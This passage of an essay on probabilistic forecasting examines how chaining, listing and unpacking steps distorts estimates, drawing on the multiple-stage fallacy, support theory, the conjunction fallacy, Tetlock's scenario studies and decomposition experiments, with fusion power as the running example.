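If a forecaster estimated the probability of each of the last five steps in a six-step chain at 53/64 of its correct value, her product would be 39% of what it should be. This extrapolates a long way from groups of 20 students guessing about one election. In two other experiments, with decks of cards, Zhao and colleagues found that supposing made people less accurate but left their average answer almost unchanged.

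Dependence between steps can also make the true probability lower than the forecaster's estimate. A fusion plant reliable enough to sell power might need expensive materials, which would make it harder for fusion to undercut its rivals. If each step has a 50% chance overall, but the second has only a 30% chance once the first succeeds, the chance of both is 15%, not the 25% found by multiplying the overall chances.

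### Reluctance to give high probabilities

Someone who gives a step a 95% chance probably feels she has almost conceded it. If she does this for 24 steps, the overall probability is 29%. To reach 90% overall, she would have to give each step 99.6%.

| Number of steps | Product if each step gets 80% | Product if each step gets 95% | Chance needed at each step for an overall 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
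| 3 | 51% | 86% | 96.5% |
| 6 | 26% | 74% | 98.3% |
| 12 | 7% | 54% | 99.1% |
| 24 | 0.5% | 29% | 99.6% |

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why the average of several forecasters' probabilities tends to be too close to 50%. If the right answer is 99%, a forecaster can err upwards by at most one point but downwards by far more, so random error lowers the average. Forecasters also give probabilities closer to 50% because they know they are missing information.

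Avoiding confident probabilities is sensible for a single question, but in a chain of steps it can lead a forecaster to count the same doubt several times. Suppose she says 80% instead of 95% at every step because she isn't sure she understands the field. Assuming the first few steps succeed, she should become more confident in her understanding, so her probabilities for later steps should rise.

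Baron and colleagues correct a group's average probability p with the formula

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Correcting with a = 2.5, a value Baron and colleagues use as an illustration, raises 80% to 97%. For an argument with six such steps, the product rises from 26% to 83%. But a forecaster can't safely apply such a correction to every chain, because they also found cases in which the original judgments were too extreme, and they note that the known biases are towards overconfidence.

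A pull towards the middle also raises low probabilities. If six steps each have a 30% chance and the forecaster gives each 40%, her product is more than five times too high. The pull makes the product too low only when most of the steps are likely, as they must be in any long chain with a likely outcome.

Yudkowsky thought that people who had read about overconfidence were especially prone to this error. For example, the market's 75% chance of Trump winning the nomination implied roughly an 80% chance of him winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance at the convention. A reader who had learned that events people call 90% likely happen less than 90% of the time might have refused to give either number.

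The number of steps is also partly up to the person making the argument. A sceptic can divide a step with a 90% chance into three smaller ones. If each new step gets 96.5%, their combined probability is still about 90%, but if each gets a modest-sounding 90%, it falls to about 73%.

### Routes that skip a step

A product covers only the futures in which every listed step happens. Silver's sixth stage was an endgame at the convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid a fight there. Suppose a candidate who has passed the first four stages has a 60% chance of an outright majority of delegates, and a 30% chance of winning a contested convention if he falls short. His chance of the nomination is then

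0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72%

A forecaster who treats the majority and the convention fight as two hurdles, and multiplies 0.6 by 0.3, gets 18%.

How much missing routes matter depends on the question. Yudkowsky at first thought they were not critical to Silver's forecast. In other cases, alternative routes may add very little probability because the outcome could hardly happen without the listed steps.

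### The case for multiplying

Because the chain rule is a theorem, anyone who accepts that every step is necessary and accepts each conditional probability must accept the product, however low. The errors above are all in the inputs or the list of steps, so showing that an argument has a long chain of steps is not enough to refute it.

Yudkowsky nevertheless concluded that people should give up the method, which he called "a doomed methodology". His other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had avoided most of the errors.

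Kaufman's probabilities were conditional. For example, his figure for the cryonics organisation going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He also considered what success at earlier steps would imply for later ones. He thought that if anyone could simulate a frozen brain at all, computers would probably be cheap and powerful, so the cost of running the simulation was unlikely to be an obstacle. He considered other routes too, and gave physical revival without a simulation less than a 0.1% chance. He had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up, so he was not looking for reasons to say no.

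He later corrected his first version, which had so many categories for unlisted problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He also conceded that people find it very hard to absorb a series of imagined successes, and that this is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

He argued for estimating each step because a direct estimate of something large and uncertain has little basis. Going through the steps makes a forecaster notice how much has to go right, and helps correct the optimism that Kahneman and Tversky saw in planners. Laboratory studies have also found that people often judge a combination of events to be more likely than it is, which can make a direct estimate too high.

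Kaufman's example of the method working is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something. Suppose 30% of visitors look at a product, 20% of those put it in their basket, and half of those pay. The business can expect 3% of visitors to buy. In his experience, such estimates do well, and much better than guessing the final rate directly. Unlike Silver, though, the business doesn't have to imagine people passing the earlier steps, because it can count what they did after passing them.

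A very low product may also be correct. Seventeen candidates entered the Republican race, and only one could win. If the five strongest had shared 90% of the probability, the other 12 would have had less than 1% each on average. Arbital says Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in August. Its firmer criticism is that, after Trump had passed four stages, Silver would have been wrong to keep giving him a 50% chance at each remaining one.

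There is little evidence that the method usually gives answers that are too low. Nobody yet knows whether cryonics will work, which leaves Yudkowsky with one resolved example, and he picked it because the forecast had gone wrong. Kaufman asked his readers for more cases of either kind. Yudkowsky's list of errors is useful regardless, but these two examples don't justify his advice to abandon the method.

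### Arguments that list many routes

The same errors can push a forecast up when an argument lists many ways for something to happen. If there are six independent routes to an outcome and each has a 20% chance, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.8⁶ = 74%

If the right figure for each of six independent routes is 10%, the probability that at least one succeeds should be 47%. People may hesitate to call a route 0.4% likely, just as they hesitate to call a step 99.6% likely. If they say 5% instead, 24 independent routes give a total of 71% rather than about 10%. An enthusiast can also add routes to raise the total as easily as a sceptic can add steps to lower the probability of a conclusion.

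Overlap between the routes inflates the total further. Suppose each of the six routes has a 65% chance of success in a quarter of possible worlds and a 5% chance in the rest, which averages to 20%. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 45%, rather than the 74% obtained by treating the routes as independent, because the successes fall mostly in the same worlds. If all six routes describe the same event, the chance is only 20%. In Kaufman's example, someone gives a 50% chance of war with Russia and a 50% chance of war with China. The chance of at least one war could then be anywhere from 50%, if the wars would always occur together, to 100%, if exactly one is certain to occur.

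Leaving out a route, by contrast, makes the total too low. So a forecaster can't assume that a list of routes errs in a particular direction. She has to check whether the routes overlap, whether their probabilities are too high, and how much the list leaves out.

### Turning one form into the other

The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model of a disaster conjunctive if several conditions must all hold for it to happen, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. The disaster's probability is at most that of the least likely condition in a conjunctive model, and at least that of the most likely condition in a disjunctive one. Two well-known arguments about AI risk, by Joseph Carlsmith and Nate Soares, take opposite forms.

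The two forms are logically equivalent, with one stated in terms of success and the other in terms of failure. "The project succeeds only if all six steps work" means the same as "the project fails if any of the six steps doesn't work". Someone who gives each step an 80% chance of working also gives it a 20% chance of failing, so both sentences imply a 26% chance of success and a 74% chance of failure.

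The difference arises when people choose which outcome to treat as needing every step to happen. Suppose two engineers are estimating whether an old dam will fail. One says that failure would need six things to go wrong, gives each an 80% chance given the ones before, and concludes that the chance of failure is 26%. The other says that survival would need six things to go right, gives each 80% in the same way, and concludes that the chance of failure is 74%. If both should have said 90% for each step, their estimates of the chance of failure should have been 53% and 47%. The same reluctance to give high probabilities led the first engineer to underestimate the risk and the second to overestimate it.

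Most real systems combine the two forms. *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems* (2018) describes machines and diseases with several possible routes to failure, each of which may need a sequence of steps. A cancer can arise through different series of mutations, for example. How a forecaster arranges the steps can affect the result more than the probability she gives each one. The table shows how the overall probability of six independent steps, each with a 50% chance, depends on their arrangement.

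| What the outcome requires | Probability |
|---|---|
| All six steps | 1.6% |
| Either of two routes with three steps each | 23% |
| Any of three routes with two steps each | 58% |
| Any one of the six steps | 98% |

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam similarly criticized Silver for assuming, without good reason, that losing a single stage would have ended Trump's campaign.

### Testing a chain

Errors are easiest to catch near the end of the chain. A forecaster can imagine reading in the news that every step but the last two has happened, then estimate the chance of the outcome before looking at the original figures. If the new estimate is much higher than the product of the original probabilities for the last two steps, those figures probably ignore what the earlier successes would have shown. Anyone who tried this with Silver's stages would have had to defend a 25% chance for a candidate who had already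 won most of the early states and outlasted most of his rivals.

Another check is to apply the same argument to competing cases. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam pointed out that every Republican candidate faced hurdles much like Trump's. If each of the 17 had a 1.6% chance, their chances would total only 27%, but one of them had to win, so the total should be 100%. That requires an average chance of about 6%, or roughly 62% at each of six stages. Silver could still have argued that Trump was weaker than average, but he would have had to explain why, given that Trump was leading the polls.

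As another test, the forecaster can merge two neighbouring steps and judge them as one, or divide a step in two. The overall probability should stay the same. If it changes a lot, it depends more on how she divided the question than on what she knows. She can also build a chain for the opposite outcome and check that the two probabilities add up to 100%. The two engineers' chains give the dam a 26% chance of failing and a 26% chance of surviving, which leaves 48% unaccounted for.

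Adding up the steps' chances of failure is a quick way to check a forecast for a long chain. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a paper on reasoning in stages by language models, uses the fact that the chance of completing every stage is at least 1 minus the sum of the stages' failure chances. If six steps each have a 5% chance of failing, the chain has at least a 70% chance of succeeding. A forecaster who gives the whole chain only a 20% chance therefore needs failure chances that add up to at least 80%, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. The paper warns that a success rate measured on a stage by itself may not hold when that stage works from the output of earlier ones.

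A forecaster can look for missing routes by crossing out one step at a time and asking whether the outcome could still happen. If it could, the forecaster estimates the probability of each remaining route and adds it to the product, after removing any overlap.

Even a chain that passes these tests may rest on a mistake nobody has noticed. The forecasting guide in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of exercises for AI forecasting systems, recommends chains of conditional probabilities but treats the result as one more piece of evidence. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Toby Ord and two colleagues, gives a way to allow for such mistakes. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full probability is

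P(outcome given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(outcome given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

Suppose a reader in August 2015 had thought Silver's argument 80% likely to be sound, and would have given Trump a 10% chance if it wasn't. The reader's overall estimate would have been 0.8 × 1.6% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 3.3%. That is about twice Silver's 1.6%, and more than half of it comes from the possibility that his argument was flawed. The effect is far greater for tiny probabilities. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is wrong and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million.

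## Listing alternatives and adding detail

The wording of a question's parts can change a forecaster's answer even if she never multiplies probabilities. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees* with fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their example was a car that fails to start. The full diagram had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for all other problems.

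People who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had attributed 39% of failures. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have grown to about 47%, but it grew to only 14%. The second group gave most of the missing probability to the causes still listed, raising the battery's share from 26% to 43%. Professional mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

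*Fault trees* also reports that a branch seemed more important when it was presented as two separate branches. Adding detail without splitting the branches made little difference.

A forecaster who lists three obstacles to fusion power and adds a line for "anything else" is therefore likely to give that line too low a probability, which makes her too optimistic. If she instead lists three ways fusion could transform the economy and adds the same line, the same mistake makes her too pessimistic.

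### Why naming the parts can raise a probability

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging it. When someone compares A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

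s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B.

Unpacking an event means naming the specific ways it could happen. This can increase the event's support by reminding people of possibilities they had forgotten. Even possibilities they had already considered may seem more important when mentioned.

Suppose a forecaster's support for "fusion will transform the economy within 20 years" is 1, and her support for "it won't" is 9. She answers 10%. If the question instead mentions cheap electricity, cheap fresh water from the sea and "some other way", their support might be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 1.8. Naming several ways to fail might similarly raise the support for failure from 9 to 14. (All these figures are invented.)

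| What the question spells out | Support for transformation | Support for no transformation | Judged probability of transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Ways to succeed | 1.8 | 9 | 17% |
| Ways to fail | 1 | 14 | 7% |
| Both | 1.8 | 14 | 11% |

The forecaster's highest answer is two and a half times her lowest, although she has learned nothing new about fusion. In this example, spelling out both outcomes returns her estimate close to its starting value, but only because the two lists happen to raise support by similar proportions.

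Tversky and Koehler tested the theory with questions about causes of death. On average, people estimated that 58% of deaths had natural causes. When people estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. This pattern, in which the probabilities judged for the parts of an event add up to more than the probability judged for the whole, is called subadditivity.

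Lumping alternatives together can even push a complete set of probabilities above 100%. Suppose four companies are racing to sell the first fusion power, and one of them is certain to win. Four people each judge a different company's chances. Each person assigns support of 1 to that company and only 2 to "one of the others", although the three rivals would get a total of 3 if they were named separately. Each person therefore answers 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, and the four answers add up to 133%.

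Good news for the whole field can make this worse. If all four companies announce successful tests, support for the named company might rise to 2 and support for "one of the others" to 3. Each person then answers 40%, for a total of 160%, although the news doesn't favour any company over its rivals. *Support Theory* reports that evidence fitting several possibilities increases subadditivity in this way, and that the effect is smaller when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities.

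In 1997 Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory to distinguish between naming several parts in one question and asking about each part separately. A person who reads "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" may lump the three together again. Separate questions prevent this, so they can produce a higher total. A forecaster who asks a different specialist about each route to a technology should therefore expect a more inflated total than one who reads the whole list to a single person.

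People with practical experience show the effect too. In an experiment on a fictional missing-person case, 32 men experienced in planning searches estimated the probability that the person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways of leaving the area gave a higher probability than those who first considered possibilities inside it. A planner who acted on the higher number might move searchers away from the right place.

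### When a longer list lowers the estimate

Unpacking a category into examples doesn't always raise its estimated probability. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that naming typical examples had no effect and naming atypical ones lowered the estimate. In related work, students thought "death from a natural cause" more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", although the two phrases cover the same deaths.

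One explanation is that people who read "a natural cause" already think of common ones such as heart disease and cancer. Mentioning asthma and flu draws their attention to weaker examples, and the words "some other natural cause" don't fully bring the stronger ones back to mind. The original version of support theory can't account for this, because it doesn't allow unpacking to reduce an event's support.

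Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found another way that detail can lower an estimate. In six studies, unpacking an event often made it seem less likely, especially when the details already came easily to mind. A longer description takes more effort to process, and people seem to treat that effort as a sign that the event is unlikely. A list can therefore raise an estimate by reminding people of possibilities, or lower it by making the event feel complicated.

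The probabilities people judge separately for a complete set of alternatives can also total less than 100%. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, describe conditions in which this happens. They attribute totals both above and below 100% to the way people gather evidence for each alternative. For example, someone who knows nothing about two obscure companies might find little reason to think that either will beat the other, and give each a 40% chance. These add up to only 80%, even if one of the companies has to win.

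These results make it unsafe to lower every estimate that comes from a long list. A list of routes to fusion's success that starts with cheap electricity may raise the estimate or not change it, while one that starts with spacecraft engines may lower it. Before trusting either estimate, the forecaster could try a list with different examples and see how much her estimate changes.

### The pull towards equal shares

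The length of the list also affects people's answers, so making them add up to 100% doesn't solve the problem. Someone who knows nothing about ten candidates may reasonably give each a one-in-ten chance. But people can divide the same possibilities in different ways, and they tend to spread probability more evenly across whichever division they have in mind. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) and Fox and Clemen (2005) studied this bias.

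Suppose a forecaster believes fusion has a 4% chance of transforming the economy, but her answers move a quarter of the way towards an equal split among the listed options. If the options are "transforms" and "doesn't transform", her answer for "transforms" is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 50%, or 15.5%. If "doesn't transform" is split into four kinds of failure, an equal share is 20%, and her answer for "transforms" falls to 8%. If "transforms" is instead split into three kinds of success and failure is left whole, three of the four options are successes, and her answers for them total nearly 22%. Each set of answers adds up to 100%, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the bias.

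Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans. They varied only the wording of the questions. For example, "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two outcomes, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. The table gives the average answers to four such questions.

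| Event | Wording that suggests two outcomes | Wording that suggests a longer list | Equal share on the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 32% | 27% | 14% |
| A sports result | 28% | 25% | 14% |
| A given share does best of the 30 in a stock index | 20% | 18% | 3% |
| A job applicant gets the offer | 60% | 48% | 10% |

The difference for the stock question could have been due to chance, and the evidence for the sports question was mixed. The other two effects were clearer. In another weather question, the event covered five of the seven items on the longer list. Giving each item equal probability would make the event 71% likely, compared with 50% if the question were split into two equally likely outcomes. The longer list raised the average answer from 57% to 67%, as the theory predicts.

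Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, with weaker effects than in the original. They found no effect when people chose between two payments instead of stating a probability. In the original study, 23% took the riskier option when the wording suggested two outcomes, and 11% did when it suggested a list. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. But the original researchers had told people that some of them would receive what they chose, and the replication did not offer this.

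The applicant question matters most for forecasting because people had some relevant evidence, an extract from a letter of recommendation, and the wording still moved their average answer by 12 points. Forecasters of transformative technologies also have some evidence, but not enough to determine a number. "Will fusion transform the economy?" suggests two outcomes and "Which technology will transform the economy next?" suggests many, but neither wording is evidence of how likely any outcome is.

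### Stories that seem likelier than their endings

Each detail added to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, because all the details have to hold, whereas in a list of alternatives any one would be enough. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often judge the more detailed version of a story to be more likely.

Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who was concerned about discrimination as a student. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first can't be more probable than the second. This error, called the conjunction fallacy, is judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is.

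The psychologists found the same mistake in professional forecasting. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that both a Russian invasion of Poland and this suspension would happen that year.

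The average probability was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. On average, forecasters gave the more specific event more than three times the probability of the broader event that included it. If they thought that only half of the possible suspensions would follow an invasion, the first figure would have to be nearly seven times as high to match the second.

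Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause. An invasion of Poland would have made a diplomatic break fairly likely, and that high conditional probability may have raised the forecasters' estimates of the chance that both events would happen. They didn't allow enough for the small chance of the invasion itself.

Adding a cause to a description raises probability estimates most when the cause is believable but not obvious. In another experiment, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. The figure was 50% when the description said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, even though this version excludes every other motive. By contrast, mentioning a dramatic rise in oil prices raised forecasters'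 estimates of the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption only from 0.22% to 0.36%. The researchers suspected that anyone who imagines such a fall already thinks of high prices.

Scenarios for new technologies often include causes that make the outcome seem more likely. "Fusion transforms the economy by 2046" may seem implausible until somebody adds that a shortage of electricity leads governments to order hundreds of identical plants. If the forecaster hadn't thought of this path, she may have good reason to raise her estimate that fusion transforms the economy by any path. But she must still give the whole story a lower probability than that revised estimate, unless she thinks no other path is possible.

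The Istanbul result doesn't show which group's estimate was less accurate. Those who considered only the suspension may have overlooked an invasion as a possible cause, making their 0.14% too low, or the invasion story may have made the other group's 0.47% too high. Neither event happened in 1983, but that doesn't settle the question, because both groups had given very low probabilities.

### Whether people misunderstood the question

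The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected to calling these answers a fallacy. On the frequentist view, there is no correct probability that a particular woman is a bank teller. He and Ralph Hertwig also argued that people understand "probable" in everyday senses such as "plausible" or "believable". Someone who hears a long description of Linda reasonably assumes it matters to the answer, and a feminist bank teller fits the description better than a bank teller does.

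Such misunderstandings may well explain part of the Linda result, but they can't easily explain all the evidence. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if the sequence of colours they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same with an extra green at the start. Whenever the longer sequence appears, the shorter one must appear too, yet 65% of the students who played for real money bet on the longer one. The question didn't use the word "probability", and the events were repeatable.

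People who see both statements about Linda may also misread "bank teller" as meaning a bank teller who isn't a feminist. The Istanbul forecasters saw only one version of their question, so they had no contrasting statement to suggest such a reading. They also chose from a numerical scale from under 0.01% to 50% or more, which makes it harder to argue that they were rating how coherent a story was.

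The critics' most useful point for forecasters is that people make fewer such mistakes with counts. Tversky and Kahneman had already found this with a health-survey question. When they asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave a higher figure for the second group. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men were in each group. That fell to 11% when students were also asked how many of the men were over 55 before being asked about the combination.

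Gigerenzer took results of this kind as evidence that people reason better about frequencies than about single events. Kahneman replied that frequencies help mostly by making it easier to notice that one group contains the other, and that the error can return when different people judge the two groups. Kahneman and Hertwig later ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, but the results, published in 2001, didn't end their disagreement.

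A forecaster can use counts without settling that dispute. She can imagine 100 possible futures, or 10,000 for a very unlikely event, and estimate how many include fusion transforming the economy. She then estimates how many of those also include the shortage and the government orders. The second number can't exceed the first. This doesn't show whether the first number is right, since she has no record of futures to count, but it does keep her from rating the whole story as more probable than the transformation alone.

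In the Linda experiments, doctoral students with advanced training in statistics did no better than other students when each saw only the detailed statement or only the simple one. A forecaster who reads a single vivid scenario also has no simpler version in front of her, so she has to make the comparison deliberately.

### Judging a whole story and judging its steps

Stories can seem too likely even if nobody adds a persuasive cause. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel published experiments in which people chose between bets on coloured marbles. One bet won if a single draw from a bag that was half red produced a red marble. Another won if seven draws in a row were red, from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back after each draw. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was slightly lower:

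0.9⁷ = 48%

A third bet was on drawing red at least once in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. Its chance of winning was 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, but most people preferred the single draw with a 50% chance. The usual explanation is that people start from the chance of one draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust far enough from it. They therefore overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will.

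Bar-Hillel's subjects judged each bet as a whole and knew the exact chance of every draw, whereas a forecaster who multiplies the steps of an argument has to estimate the chance of each one. If the forecaster tends to underestimate the steps, the errors compound, so the product can be too low despite Bar-Hillel's result.

Both errors can occur in the same forecast. Suppose a plan has seven steps, each with a true 90% chance of success given the ones before. A manager who judges the plan as a whole might start near 90%, adjust down a little, and answer 70%. If he instead judges each step separately and cautiously gives it an 80% chance, the product is only 21%. The correct figure is 48%, so the first estimate is too optimistic and the second is far too pessimistic.

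The errors reverse for a list of alternative routes. Suppose there are seven independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success. A forecaster who judges them as a whole might put the chance of at least one success at 30%, when it is 52%. If the forecaster estimates each route separately and overstates its chance, the combined figure will be too high.

Earlier studies of compound events, as Tversky and Kahneman summarise them, found that people usually gave two events together a higher probability than the product of the probabilities they gave for each step. The two methods therefore disagree, but this doesn't show which one is wrong. With marbles, the product is right because the experimenter has counted them. In the health survey, students estimated on average that 30% of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack, while others estimated that 59% of men over 55 had had one. For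 both figures to be right, about half of all the men would have to be over 55, which is far too many for a sample of adults of every age. At least one figure is therefore wrong, and outside evidence about age or heart disease could show which.

A forecaster can't work out the probability of a transformative technology by counting outcomes, so if her direct estimate is much higher than the product of her probabilities for the steps, she has to look for evidence about the particular steps.

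### Experts who imagined too many futures

Scenario planners add both alternatives and detail. They ask clients to imagine a wide range of futures and write a full story of how each could come about, partly to counter overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, tested this method in exercises he reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

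The book divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds more easily. Foxes were usually the better forecasters. If considering more possibilities corrects overconfidence, scenario exercises should have made hedgehogs more like foxes.

Tetlock's exercises dealt with the political and economic futures of Canada and Japan, and the participants included specialists on each country and experts on other subjects. According to the blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, participants saw several alternative scenarios before starting their own analysis. They judged the chances of broad outcomes and of more specific paths to them.

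The exercises made the forecasts worse. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) reports that participants raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen, and that the effect was greatest among foxes who were experts on the subject. Hedgehogs more easily dismissed scenarios that conflicted with their theory, while foxes could see how each scenario might come true, and their knowledge of the country helped them fill in the details.

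The experts' probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes also added up to more than 1. According to support theory, this could happen because each scenario increased the support for the outcome it described, and the experts didn't reduce their support for the other outcomes by the same amount.

Suppose an expert gives a country a 70% chance of continuing much as before, a 20% chance of gradual reform and a 10% chance of breaking up. After reading detailed scenarios about reform and break-up, she raises their chances to 40% and 30% but leaves the first at 70%. The total is now 140%. Dividing each figure by 1.4 brings the total back to 100% and gives 50%, 29% and 21%. Her estimate of the chance of a break-up has roughly doubled just because she read a detailed description of one.

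This matters for transformative technologies because few people write scenarios about the dull outcome in which little changes. An expert who has read ten accounts of how fusion could remake the economy needs to spend as much effort on how it could disappoint, including causes that nobody has turned into a story. But Tetlock's participants were judging countries that mostly stayed stable. If a country had broken up, the scenarios might have seemed to improve the forecasts, so the results are better evidence that scenarios raise probability estimates than that the higher estimates are always less accurate.

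Thinking about alternatives doesn't have to make forecasts worse. The Good Judgment Project's scenario course made forecasts more accurate. It encouraged people to imagine new futures, but warned them against overpredicting change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. Tetlock's earlier participants considered scenarios without that training, but they also answered different questions, so comparing the two groups can't show how much the warnings helped.

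## Whether breaking a question down makes forecasts more accurate

Splitting a question can change a forecast without improving it. Suppose a forecaster gives fusion a 10% chance of transforming the economy, then breaks the question into steps and raises her estimate to 20%. Her expected Brier score improves only if the true chance is above 15%, halfway between her two answers. Researchers need questions whose answers they can check to find out whether decomposition helped.

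Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner consider decomposition a key element in the superforecasters' success, according to *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024). But superforecasters might do well with any method, so experiments that give similar people the same question in two forms provide better evidence.

### Quantities that few people know

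The early experiments asked people to estimate quantities instead of probabilities. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students to estimate up to five numbers, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in a year. About half the students answered directly. The rest answered a series of smaller questions, and the researchers combined their answers. To estimate the number of American families, for example, students gave the population and the average family size.

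The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a perfect answer scores 1 and an answer of half or double the true value scores 2. The researchers tested three groups of students, one of which answered only three of the questions. The table gives the median error in each group.

| Quantity | Direct estimates | Decomposed estimates |
|---|---|---|
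| American families | 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3, 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts in a year | 5.3, 5.4, 5.9 | 2.2, 2.3, 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film used in a year | 21.1, 10.2, 5.1 | 2.1, 7.0, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced in a year | 103.2, 18.0, 9.0 | 2.1, 7.4, 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 831.3, 351.0 | 147.8, 184.7 |

The decomposed estimates were significantly better in 9 of the 13 comparisons and worse in only one, by a trivial margin. Decomposition helped most with the quantities students knew least about. For tobacco, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed ones. But the decomposed estimates for the postcards were still far from the true figure of 66.5 million.

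The researchers chose the smaller questions themselves, preferring ones people would know something about. In a small follow-up, 11 students who had to choose their own questions did worse on both problems than 11 who received a ready-made list, although the differences could have been due to chance. Someone forecasting fusion is usually in the first group's position, because she has to write her own list.

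In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) suspected that decomposition helps only when the answer is a very large number that people are unsure about. They randomly assigned 280 people to direct or decomposed versions of ten problems. Decomposition reduced the average error in five of the six problems whose correct answer was above 3.5 million. Direct estimates of the number of car accidents in a year were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and decomposed estimates by a factor of 1.9.

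The other four problems had answers of about 4,000 or less, and decomposition increased the error in three. People who directly estimated how many Argentines moved to the United States each year were typically wrong by a factor of 4.9, compared with a factor of 47 for people who used decomposition. Decomposition also didn't always help when people were unsure of the answer. Direct estimates of the number of bank failures were wrong by a factor of ten, and decomposed estimates by a factor of almost 20, although chance could explain that difference. MacGregor and Armstrong warn that their overall significance tests overstate the evidence, because the same people answered several problems.

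Decomposition may help with huge numbers partly because people have little sense of whether a direct answer is reasonable. The original 1975 article misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, and later papers repeated the figure without correction. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends the method mainly for highly uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or in unfamiliar units.

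MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to have similar trouble with tiny numbers, such as one in ten million, but their experiment tested only large ones. Probabilities of 4% and 12% are neither huge nor tiny, so their results give little reason to expect decomposition to improve forecasts in that range.

### Why errors cancel, and when they don't

Suppose a direct estimate of some quantity is typically wrong by a factor of 10. The forecaster can instead multiply three parts, each of which she typically gets wrong by a factor of 2. If her errors are independent, some will probably be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The product is typically wrong by a factor of

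2^√3 = 3.3

The product is less accurate than any of its parts but much more accurate than her direct estimate, because she knew the parts much better than the whole. If her direct estimate had been wrong by only a factor of 2, decomposition would have given a less accurate estimate.

The gain also disappears if the errors have a common cause, because they then compound. If a forecaster overestimates each of three parts by a factor of 2, their product is too high by a factor of 8. Errors also compound when a forecaster understates every step of an argument.

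The Argentine problem met neither condition. People disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total, and their errors weren't independent.

If a breakdown leaves out a part, asking more people the same questions won't correct the error. One of the tobacco questions was what share of the crop was exported. If the true share was 30%, an estimate that left out exports would be 30% too low, even if every other answer was right.

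### Splitting a probability by scenario
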